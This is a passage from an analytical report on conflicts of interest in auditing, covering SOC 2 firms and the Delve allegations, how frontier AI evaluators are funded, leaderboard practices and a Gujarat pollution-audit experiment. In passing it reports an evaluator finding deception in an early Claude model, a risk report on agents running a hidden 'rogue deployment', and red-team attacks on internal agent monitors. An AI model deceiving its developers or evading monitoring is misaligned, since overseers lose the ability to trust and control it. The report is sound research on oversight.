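In February 2026, several CPAs who perform SOC 2 examinations warned in the Journal of Accountancy that promises of fast and easy reports were pressuring firms to cut corners. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, said that platforms were trying to dictate how accountants work without understanding the standards accountants must follow. Some platforms promised "compliance" within weeks or even hours, though SOC 2 examinations never use that term. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, which Desai runs, described firms whose reports were identical except for the client's logo.

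The accountants were also concerned that a firm's independence could come into question if it agreed to an unrealistic deadline, or if the platform that referred the client had promised a favourable outcome. In a rushed examination, the auditor may also take the client's word for things that need testing.

The platforms reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. This deserves some weight, because collecting evidence automatically can make a report affordable for small suppliers without reducing the testing. Linton accepted that the tools could improve examinations as long as firms maintained quality. The critics also have an interest, because they work for established firms that charge more, and Linton spoke of "intense fee pressures" on mid-sized ones. None of the critics gave figures for how often a cheap report turned out to be wrong.

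Every firm's report is also called a SOC 2 report. Jeff Krull of the accounting firm Baker Tilly pointed out that one bad report can circulate on social media even if there are a hundred good ones, so careful firms suffer for the mistakes of careless ones. The AICPA was exploring a "SOC Quality Center" that would give participating firms a badge of quality. It might help customers tell strict firms from lenient ones, provided lenient firms couldn't easily get the badge too.

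### The Delve allegations

A month later, DeepDelver (2026), writing anonymously as an employee of a client, alleged in *Delve* that the platform Delve produced fake evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that accounting firms signed them without checking. Delve denies this, and the allegations below remain unproven.

DeepDelver's main evidence is a set of draft reports that leaked through links in a publicly accessible spreadsheet. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the set, 493 shared the same sentence about software that scans devices for threats. The repetition is weak evidence by itself, since many small software companies use similar security measures and could describe them in the same standard words.

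The test results are harder to explain. DeepDelver notes that the client supplies the description of its system, but the auditor must write the tests and their conclusions. The leak included 259 "Type II" reports, which cover how well controls worked over a period, often three months. DeepDelver found identical tests and conclusions in all 259, including the same missing word in a sentence about security incidents. Each report also had the same explanation for why the auditor could not test the deletion of former customers' data: no customer had left during the period. Young companies with few customers might well go three months without losing one, but if each had a 99% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all 259 did would be only about 7%. If each had a 95% chance, it would be roughly one in 600,000.

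In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve said that it does not issue reports. It said that it gives clients a draft to edit, and that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final version. It also said that overlap between reports is "expected" because many clients adopt the same standard set of controls, and that the templates came from the auditors.

Standard controls would explain identical descriptions and perhaps identical tests, but not identical results. Delve's better defence is that these were drafts. A sentence saying that no customer had left could have been a placeholder for the auditor to check and replace. DeepDelver anticipated this defence and compared some drafts with the final reports that clients had published. It found no difference except the auditor's digital signature. If that held for most clients, the defence would fail, but DeepDelver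 shows the comparison for only a few. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advised Delve's clients to get written confirmation that the auditors had designed and carried out their own tests. Unlike the reports, an auditor's working papers should be enough to settle whether the auditor did so.

### Who chose the auditors?

DeepDelver also alleged that more than 99% of Delve's clients had used one of two audit firms in the previous six months, one for SOC 2 and the other for ISO 27001, an international security standard. The figure can't be confirmed from the leak. DeepDelver says the spreadsheet listed audits by the SOC 2 firm, so that firm was bound to dominate it. And 494 reports would cover at most 29% of the 1,700 customers Delve said it had. DeepDelver also describes a report that a different, more reputable firm had signed for one well-known client.

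Delve said that clients could bring their own auditor or take one from its network. Scape, a client, referred instead to auditors "assigned to the customers" in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026). Both descriptions may be accurate, because a start-up that buys a platform to save time has little reason to look for its own auditor and may just accept the one the platform offers.

In DeepDelver's account of the sale, one client compared prices. Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2 and came down to $13,000. When the client mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour test of the client's defences. DeepDelver later contacted the two audit firms directly and got a quote of less than $2,000 for both examinations. Even at $50 an hour, $2,000 pays for only 40 hours of work. The client wanted a cheap report quickly, and admits that it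 adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, but nothing in the account suggests that it wanted a lenient auditor.

If the account is right, a market can give clients lenient verdicts they never sought, which differs from the switching and catering described earlier. But the case doesn't show why Delve used those two firms. They may have been the cheapest, the fastest or the ones with room for hundreds of clients. Showing selection for leniency would require records of how many referrals each firm received over time, and whether firms that reported more problems later received fewer. Platforms have such records, but a leak of one firm's drafts doesn't include them.

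One scandal also cannot show how common the problem is. Delve drew attention because of DeepDelver's allegations, so it is not a representative sample of the dozens of platforms.

### Fabrication is worse than leniency

DeepDelver alleges that the auditors didn't look at the evidence, whereas a lenient auditor looks at it but overlooks or excuses some faults. An auditor that signs everything gives buyers no information, while even the lax test in the earlier market of 1,000 developers gave them a little.

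The distinction also affects the remedy, because clearer standards and a higher fee might make a lenient firm stricter but wouldn't stop a firm that never reviews the evidence. Leniency is also much harder to prove. Copied sentences exposed the Delve case, but a firm that tested each client separately and excused too much would not have produced them.

The case offers some evidence about the chance of exposure. Customers had been receiving reports from Delve's clients for months or years, but each customer normally sees one supplier's report at a time, and SOC 2 reports go only to specified readers. Nobody outside could compare hundreds of them until the leak. DeepDelver's employer lost several deals when prospective customers asked for evidence behind its claims, but quite a few others didn't open the report.

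### What happened to Delve and its clients

On 24 March, according to TechInformed, Delve offered its clients free repeat audits and security tests. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik conceded that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said that it was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, halting any automation that touched the auditors' work and making sure that clients could communicate directly with their auditors. He also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen company data and used it in a smear campaign. Theft would not make the documents false, though Kaushik maintains that the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context.

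Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Delve's co-founder, Selin Kocalar, described this as "parting ways".

At least one company that obtained its security certifications through Delve, LiteLLM, has sought new ones. The company makes widely used software that connects applications to AI models, and in late March attackers slipped malicious code into its releases. DigitalToday reports that LiteLLM then turned to Vanta, a rival platform, and said it would choose its own independent auditor. LiteLLM has since announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that the new examination is complete. The attack doesn't prove that the old certificates were wrong, because attackers can also breach a properly audited company.

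The attack still led to a lawsuit. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, had confirmed a data breach that came through LiteLLM. Two people then filed a proposed class action in federal court in Texas against Mercor, LiteLLM's maker and Delve. According to ComplianceHub's summary, their amended complaint of 5 April repeats the allegation of 494 fabricated reports. Mercor was not a Delve client, so the plaintiffs have to trace their harm from Mercor to LiteLLM, and from there to certificates that LiteLLM displayed. They did not sue the audit firms that signed the reports. A platform between client and auditor may therefore take some of the blame that would otherwise give the auditor a reason to be careful.

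### Reviewing the auditors

American accounting firms already undergo peer review, in which an outside accountant checks a sample of a firm's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the AICPA's May 2026 guidance for these reviewers on finding the problems that platforms can cause. Reviewers should find out how a firm uses platforms, ask whether its timelines are reasonable and check that it adapts each examination to the client. If they see signs of trouble, they may select several SOC 2 examinations, often about five, from different partners and compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's.

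A reviewer needs to compare reports because a copied report can look perfectly good by itself, and a reviewer can never detect the copying from one file. If a firm copies half of its reports from a template and a reviewer picks five at random, there is an 81% chance that at least two are copies. If the firm copies only a fifth of its reports, the chance falls to 26%. Choosing files from different partners also helps the reviewer tell whether the fault lies with one partner or with the whole firm.

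If risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer may conclude that the work fell short of professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality procedures or let an outsider review completed examinations. The AICPA also checks the reviewers through its "enhanced oversight" programme, in which a specialist goes over a reviewer's work on a particular examination to see whether the conclusion was right. The AICPA considers the programme effective. It also planned, from June, to contact review leaders early in the process when the firm under review has SOC 2 clients.

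These measures target the right signs of the conduct that DeepDelver alleged, but they would do less about ordinary leniency. A firm could write a different report for every client, take a reasonable time over each and still accept weak evidence. A reviewer would have to repeat some of the tests to find out whether the clients' controls work, because comparing reports can't show that.

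## How AI evaluators are hired and paid

Developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models do most of their safety testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study of 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, found that 68% were internal. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, roughly two per card, and the same few evaluators appear across developers.

The researchers identified who carried out each evaluation cited in a card and traced that evaluator's funders. The funding was more concentrated than chance alone would produce, and some of it came from developers themselves.

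This method depends on what developers, evaluators and funders disclose. If a developer commissioned an outside evaluation, disliked the result and left it out of the card, the study would miss it, and that is what assessor shopping would look like. Counting evaluations also gives a short automated test the same weight as weeks of expert probing. The study traced funding but didn't compare verdicts, so it can't show whether evaluators with developer funding were more lenient.

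Developers mostly decide when to bring in outside evaluators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, which promises outside evaluation if the company decides a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The assessment gave OpenAI a score of 25% on having third parties replicate its evaluations. Some rules now require outside scrutiny. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois bill SB 315 would require large developers to retain an independent auditor every year, but developers would still choose the auditor.

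There are few evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* names four specialised private ones (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government bodies, one American and one British. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* says that frontier companies choose and pay for their own evaluations. The claim about choosing is largely right, but some of the best-known evaluators refuse developers' money.

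### Evaluators that refuse developers' money

METR is a nonprofit, funded by donations, that studies what advanced models can do and how well companies control them. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to disclosing in its reports any conflict that it could not remove. METR says on its donation page that it does not accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, or gifts made at their direction. It can afford to refuse such gifts for now. In August 2026, METR announced on its *Updates* page that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

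The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has a similar rule. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives, and that it took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind. AVERI does accept API credits (prepaid use of a company's models) from six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

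Even when an evaluator refuses fees, the developer may still set the scope of the review. Several of METR's reviews cover named sections of Anthropic's own risk reports, such as the one on automated research, so METR was judging arguments that Anthropic had written. A reviewer can find mistakes in those arguments that the company missed, but can more easily overlook a risk that the company never wrote about. METR took a broader approach for its first Frontier Risk Report, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them.

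Evaluators have more freedom to publish than the word "client" suggests, though with conditions. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team access to its offices and systems similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessment results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company will have no veto over the six evaluators' conclusions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

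A right to redact is weaker than a veto, but how much weaker depends on what counts as sensitive. Few people would object if Anthropic removed instructions for getting around a safeguard, but if it could also remove evidence that a safeguard had failed, readers would see METR's conclusion without the reason for it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) shows how an evaluator can reduce this problem. In it, METR lists the private evidence it saw, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark each conclusion that relies on such evidence.

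Developers also sometimes publish an outside evaluator's harsh verdict themselves. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users or developers, found so much deception in an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card in May 2025. This was fairly easy to do because the verdict concerned a version that Anthropic did not release. Publishing the same finding about a model already on sale would do the developer much more harm.

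### Access as payment

An evaluator that takes no fee may still need something only the developer can give. METR's partner companies have given it access to models, along with tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for model use. If an evaluator would otherwise have to buy $1 million of model use a year, free use saves it $1 million a year, which it can spend on salaries.

Private access is harder still to replace. An accounting firm that loses a client can look for another to replace the income, but an evaluator that loses access to OpenAI's unreleased models can't get it from anyone else. In the earlier condition for honesty, *dV* ≥ *G*, *G* was the future profit from a client that would leave after a bad result. For a nonprofit, *G* is the value of future access, which could be large if donors fund the evaluator because it has inside access to the leading companies.

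*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might cost them future access, even if nobody censors them. The paper treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the grant period, but a company's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them.

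The same paper examined twelve evaluation projects in Africa and found that evaluators with authority over a test's design but not over the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which requires that an evaluator be able to publish, continue its work and run adversarial tests without risking its access. An evaluator that relies on someone else's infrastructure therefore starts with a lower score. The paper did not measure whether dependent evaluators reached more lenient verdicts.

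METR's recent history suggests that an evaluator doesn't always lose access after an unflattering report. Its Frontier Risk Report concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic nevertheless widened METR's access in October, and OpenAI let a METR employee and a colleague from another research group attack its monitoring for three weeks.

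But METR may be unusual. A company that cut off the best-known evaluator in the field would attract unwanted attention, while few people would notice if it stopped answering a small evaluator's emails. Evaluators that lost access early also publish less, so their experience is harder to find.

Developers can also favour some findings over others without punishing anyone. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht points out that developers decide who gets access and which results to feature in system cards. He argues that they have used somewhat frightening results about capabilities to their own advantage. A finding that a model can do expert-level hacking may alarm a regulator but impress a customer. Developer influence might therefore favour evaluators that exaggerate what a model can do, as well as evaluators that are easy on its safeguards. These two errors need to be measured separately,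 because an evaluator could avoid the first and still make the second.

### What donors bring with them

Philanthropy removes the developer's fee but makes evaluators dependent on a small number of donors. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, publishes every donation of $70,000 or more. Its *Funders* page shows at least $34.6 million from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, between March 2025 and October 2026, two thirds of it in a single gift of $22.7 million.

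According to the blog post *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the philanthropic vehicle of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017. The post puts this at 30 to 40% of all the funding it could trace. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so an evaluator that takes no money from developers can still depend on a donor who has had a stake in one.

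A foundation that gives money because it fears a catastrophe might unintentionally favor evaluators that find alarming results when it renews grants. This would select for alarm, the opposite of the leniency that a developer's fee selects for. The two biases don't cancel out within any particular report.

Philanthropic funding can also disappear. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 wiped out about $32 million a year in AI safety grants. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. METR's $71 million suggests that philanthropy may be sufficient for the most famous evaluator, but lesser-known ones can hardly count on similar support.

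Epoch AI has also taken money from a developer. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contract prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's involvement until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024, when OpenAI prominently featured o3's FrontierMath score. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, later admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

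Nobody showed that o3's score was wrong, and Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems. But readers who saw an impressive score on an independent benchmark could not know that the company being scored had paid for the benchmark. Disclosure would have taken Epoch very little effort. Its later list of donors is more detailed than most, but it covers only who gave money, and readers also need to know who owns a test and who has seen its answers.

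### A commercial evaluator inside Anthropic

The clearest case of a frontier developer paying its evaluator is Anthropic's deal with Accenture, a large consulting company. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would work inside Anthropic. Faculty will try to break the safeguards on Anthropic's models and assess the models' alignment, or how closely they behave as their developers intend. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, an average of at least $200 million a year, which is more than METR raised in its record six months.

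Anthropic directly funds its independent evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that, when announcing the funding, the company conceded that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't yet exist. There are also no standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

Stanciuc reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This gives Accenture some leverage, because Anthropic wouldn't want to lose it as a customer. But Accenture also helps other companies deploy AI, and a harsh public verdict on Claude might embarrass the consultants who had recommended it. Mathis and colleagues found that income from other work can keep an assessor honest, because a scandal would put that income at risk. The protection is weaker if the other income also depends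 on the client's reputation.

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter proposing stricter terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar evaluators from doing other significant business with the company, a condition that Accenture seems to fail, and would forbid any payment that depends on the findings. Evaluators would have full editorial control, with only time-limited redactions for matters such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Their funding would have to continue even if their conclusions were unflattering.

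People from METR, SecureBio and other evaluators signed the letter in a personal capacity. Those evaluators could gain work if companies adopted terms that excluded large consultancies. Many other signatories, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, have no obvious business interest in the outcome.

Anthropic's criteria are fairly close to the letter's. Its October update says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criterion better than Accenture does. Neither can do the work without Anthropic's rooms, equipment and permission, so the operational criterion is hard for any embedded evaluator to meet.

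| Evaluator | Main source of money | What developers supply |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, none from frontier companies' employees | Access, tokens and, at Anthropic, office space |
| AVERI | Sources other than frontier companies | API credits |
| Epoch AI | Mostly donations | Payment for FrontierMath, from OpenAI |
| Accenture | Anthropic, for this work | Direct funding and access like an employee's |

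### Certificates for AI agents

Frontier models get most of the attention, but far more companies build products on them than develop them. A start-up that sells a customer-service agent is much like the software suppliers that buy SOC 2 reports. Its customers want reassurance, and AIUC-1 provides a certificate that the start-up can give them.

Its creator is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported AIUC's joint offering with the AICPA on 19 October. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. Desai says it adds technical tests of the agents to the SOC 2 examination.

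Companies pay for their own SOC 2 examinations, so the joint offering starts with the developer paying. It is much stricter than a paid listing because the developer has to undergo tests. As in the earlier market of 1,000 developers, whether those tests select for careful developers depends on their false pass rate, which nobody has published.

The offering's quarterly retests are an improvement on an annual examination. If an update breaks a safeguard at a random point in the year, and the next test is sure to find the fault, an annual test finds it after six months on average and a quarterly test after six weeks. The advantage is smaller if tests can miss faults. Four different tests, each with a 50% chance of finding a certain fault, would find it 94% of the time, but the same test repeated four times might miss it every time for the same reason.

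More frequent tests also mean the assessor might have to fail a paying client more often. If the assessor passes a doubtful agent in March, it will find the same fault harder to report in June, because customers will ask why it said nothing before. Hiring a different assessor each quarter would avoid this.

AIUC may have more reason than an ordinary certifier to avoid leniency, because an underwriter that insures the agents it certifies has to pay when they cause harm. This incentive works only if the policy covers the harms and the claims arrive while the underwriter is still liable for them.

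### Rankings that sell services to the ranked

Public leaderboards resemble paid listings in that some of their operators sell services to the developers whose models they rank. The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena. Visitors type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into a ranking. The ranking measures what people like rather than safety, but its problems show how a developer can benefit from a leaderboard's rules without anyone altering a score.

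In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these votes and found that a few developers could privately test several versions of a model, look at the scores and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. As in the earlier calculation for the best of several attempts, if the scores of 27 equally good versions differed only by luck, the best score would on average be two standard deviations too high.

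Meta's versions presumably differed in quality too, and a company that tests 27 designs and releases the best has done nothing wrong. The bias comes from luck in the scores, and it shrinks if the operator scores the released model on new votes. Even then, the score applies to the public model only if it is the version people voted on. In April 2025 an "experimental" Llama 4 reached second place, but the version Meta released ranked far lower when LMArena added it.

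Private testing also gave developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data from the Arena's votes and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received 29.7%. They trained a model on such data and found relative gains of up to 112% on a test built to resemble the Arena. A developer with more data could therefore improve its rank without making its model much better at anything else.

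LMArena replied that it had publicly described its policy on private tests since March 2024, and that any developer was free to submit more models. It saw no sense in publishing scores for models that nobody else could use. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to know which available model is best, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know how many versions a developer tested to get a score. LMArena could have published that number without naming the versions. Several of the people who wrote the study worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the dispute.

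After the Llama 4 episode, LMArena tightened its rules on what developers may submit and agreed to revise how it chooses which models to show. It also became a company, raised $100 million from investors in May 2025, and in September began selling evaluations to businesses, including the developers on its leaderboard.

Such an operator can't easily sell a better rank, because the public casts the votes. But it can allow a developer more private tests, give it more data, or keep its old models on the list longer. The study attributed these advantages to the operator's policies and did not show that anybody had paid for them. The private tests also came before the paid service, so the service can't have caused them. Still, an operator whose customers benefit from such policies now has a financial reason to keep them.

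### The White House accord

In late 2026 the largest developers promised more work for outside evaluators. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page document that President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September. Under its four layers of control, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports.

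The external auditor judges whether the controls work, which does not establish that the model is safe. SOC 2 audits have the same limitation. A company could monitor its models exactly as its procedures require, but those procedures might check for the wrong thing.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Its deadlines were set only in December. Stan reports that companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

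Oddly, each company will hire its auditor before the company's own standards are in place. If the auditor advises on them during January, it will later have to judge controls it helped design. Desai warns about this and thinks such a firm's objectivity would deserve scrutiny.

Desai's main complaint is that the accord doesn't define independence. As a result, the accord doesn't make clear whether Accenture's other business with Anthropic matters, or whether an evaluator that relies on the developer's credits can count as independent. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and undergo independent quality review.

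Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible audit market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. That is plausible, and the earlier models of competition would predict it when buyers can't tell the two apart. But both critics sell audits, and rules on qualifications would tend to favour established firms such as theirs over a new nonprofit with better technical staff but no accreditation.

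The Center for Democracy and Technology, which sells no audits, has similar worries. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), it warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For example, a company might answer criticism after an accident by citing a favourable audit that never covered the cause.

The accord could still improve matters. Before 2026, frontier developers could decline all outside scrutiny, and *Frontier AI Auditing* described participation as voluntary and limited to a few companies. Six developers have now publicly promised to give an outside auditor access by a set date. Even a lenient auditor with access may notice problems that no auditor would have found from outside.

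### No direct evidence of leniency

No published study appears to have measured whether AI evaluators are more lenient when the developer pays them. The harshest findings described here came from METR and Apollo Research. METR takes no money from the companies it judges, so its candour doesn't show whether a paid evaluator would be equally candid.

Comparing published results wouldn't show whether developer payment selects for lenient evaluators. If paid evaluators passed 85% of the systems they tested and unpaid evaluators passed 70%, every evaluator could still have been equally strict. The paid ones might have tested customer-service agents for data leaks while the unpaid ones tested frontier models for deception. Developers might also have hired evaluators only for systems they expected to pass, or left the failures out of their system cards.

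The missing test would have two evaluators judge the same version of a system. The developer would choose and pay one of them. A third party would pick the other at random from the same pool of qualified evaluators and pay it from a separate fund. Both would apply the same standard, with the same access and number of hours, and neither would see the other's verdict before reporting its own. The researchers would record every verdict, including those the developer would prefer to keep private.

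This takes fewer assessments than comparing two separate groups because both evaluators assess the same systems. Suppose again that the chosen evaluators pass 85% of systems and the assigned ones pass 70%, and that on 5% of systems only the chosen evaluator gives a fail. About 85 systems would then be enough to detect the difference reliably. At the earlier price of $100,000 each, the second assessments would cost $8.5 million, although a deep study of a frontier model would cost far more than $100,000 per system.

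Using scores would further reduce the number of systems the test needs. If the evaluators' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10 points, 18 systems would be enough to detect an average difference of 10 points, and about 65 would be enough to detect a difference of five. Six frontier developers might together release that many major models in a few years.

A gap would not show by itself whether the developer's choice or the developer's money was responsible. Two further arrangements could separate them.

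| Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the arrangement tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | The usual commercial arrangement |
| Developer | Separate fund | The effect of choice without the fee |
| Third party, at random | Developer | The effect of the fee without the choice |
| Third party, at random | Separate fund | The baseline |

If the evaluators in the second row were as lenient as those in the first, changing who pays would do little good while developers could still choose their evaluators. If those in the third row were lenient too, that would suggest evaluators are lenient toward the company that pays them, even when it didn't choose them.

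Even this design can't show whether the stricter evaluators are more accurate. The assigned evaluators might fail sound systems by mistake, perhaps because they understand the products less well than evaluators chosen by the developers. The researchers could check by planting known faults, such as a secretly disabled safeguard, in some of the test systems, since passing one of these systems would clearly be an error. About 23 planted faults for each kind of evaluator would be enough to tell a false pass rate of 60% from one of 20%.

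Frontier developers would have to agree to all this, and a company that expected to look bad could refuse. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing assessors in the market for certified agents. They could build a simple customer-service agent with known faults, set up a small company to sell it and apply for certificates from several assessors, much as New York State sent undercover cars to its garages. They would need a standard-setter's permission to deceive its assessors. A body such as the AICPA or AIUC could also run the test itself and learn which of its assessors missed the faults.

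## Changing who chooses the assessor, who pays and what is published

In an experiment on how factories hire pollution auditors, economists changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the work, and false reports fell by about 80%. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on how AI developers hire their evaluators.

Three changes could make a lenient assessor less useful to an AI developer. Someone other than the developer could choose the assessor, the assessor's income could stop depending on the verdict, and a public record could show every assessment a developer begins. Each change is possible without the others. For example, a developer could pay an assessor it did not choose, or choose one that a common fund pays.

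### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

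The regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

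Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to study all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants followed new rules, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the work and left a small profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced *back-checks*, in which a second party repeats part of an assessment to test the first assessor's accuracy. The colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.

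In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

### Readings just below the limit

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants that still hired their own auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with independent measurements in both groups.

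| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| All readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The particle readings measure fine dust in boiler smoke, and "just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Real emissions don't cluster in that range so neatly, so auditors who worked for the plants must have made up many of their readings. An invented reading in that range lets the plant pass without looking suspiciously good, and it costs less than a real measurement.

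If the back-checks were right, auditors hired by the plants passed at least 65% of the readings that should have failed. Under the new rules, that figure fell to about 14%. In the earlier market of 1,000 developers with the bad mix of applicants, a certificate was good news only if the false pass rate was below about 42%, and the rate for Gujarat's auditors fell from well above that threshold to well below it.

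In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for plants in both groups. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two groups and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new rules. Firms became stricter when their incentives changed, so the improvement didn't depend on honest firms replacing lenient ones.

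Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a 28% cut in emissions. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Its size is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group had a large influence on the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

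The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or disconnected utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases below one and a half times the limit. Accurate AI assessments might also change little if nobody acted on a bad result.

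### Four changes in one package

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test them separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Paying auditors from a central pool would not stop a plant from shopping for a favourable one if the plant still chose its auditor. Random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or hand part of it back to the plant. Even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

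Two of the changes may have had effects of their own. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Firms that had recently had a surprise back-check also reported more accurately at plants that still hired them directly. These findings are weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomly assign either change by itself.

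Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the package cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warned that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

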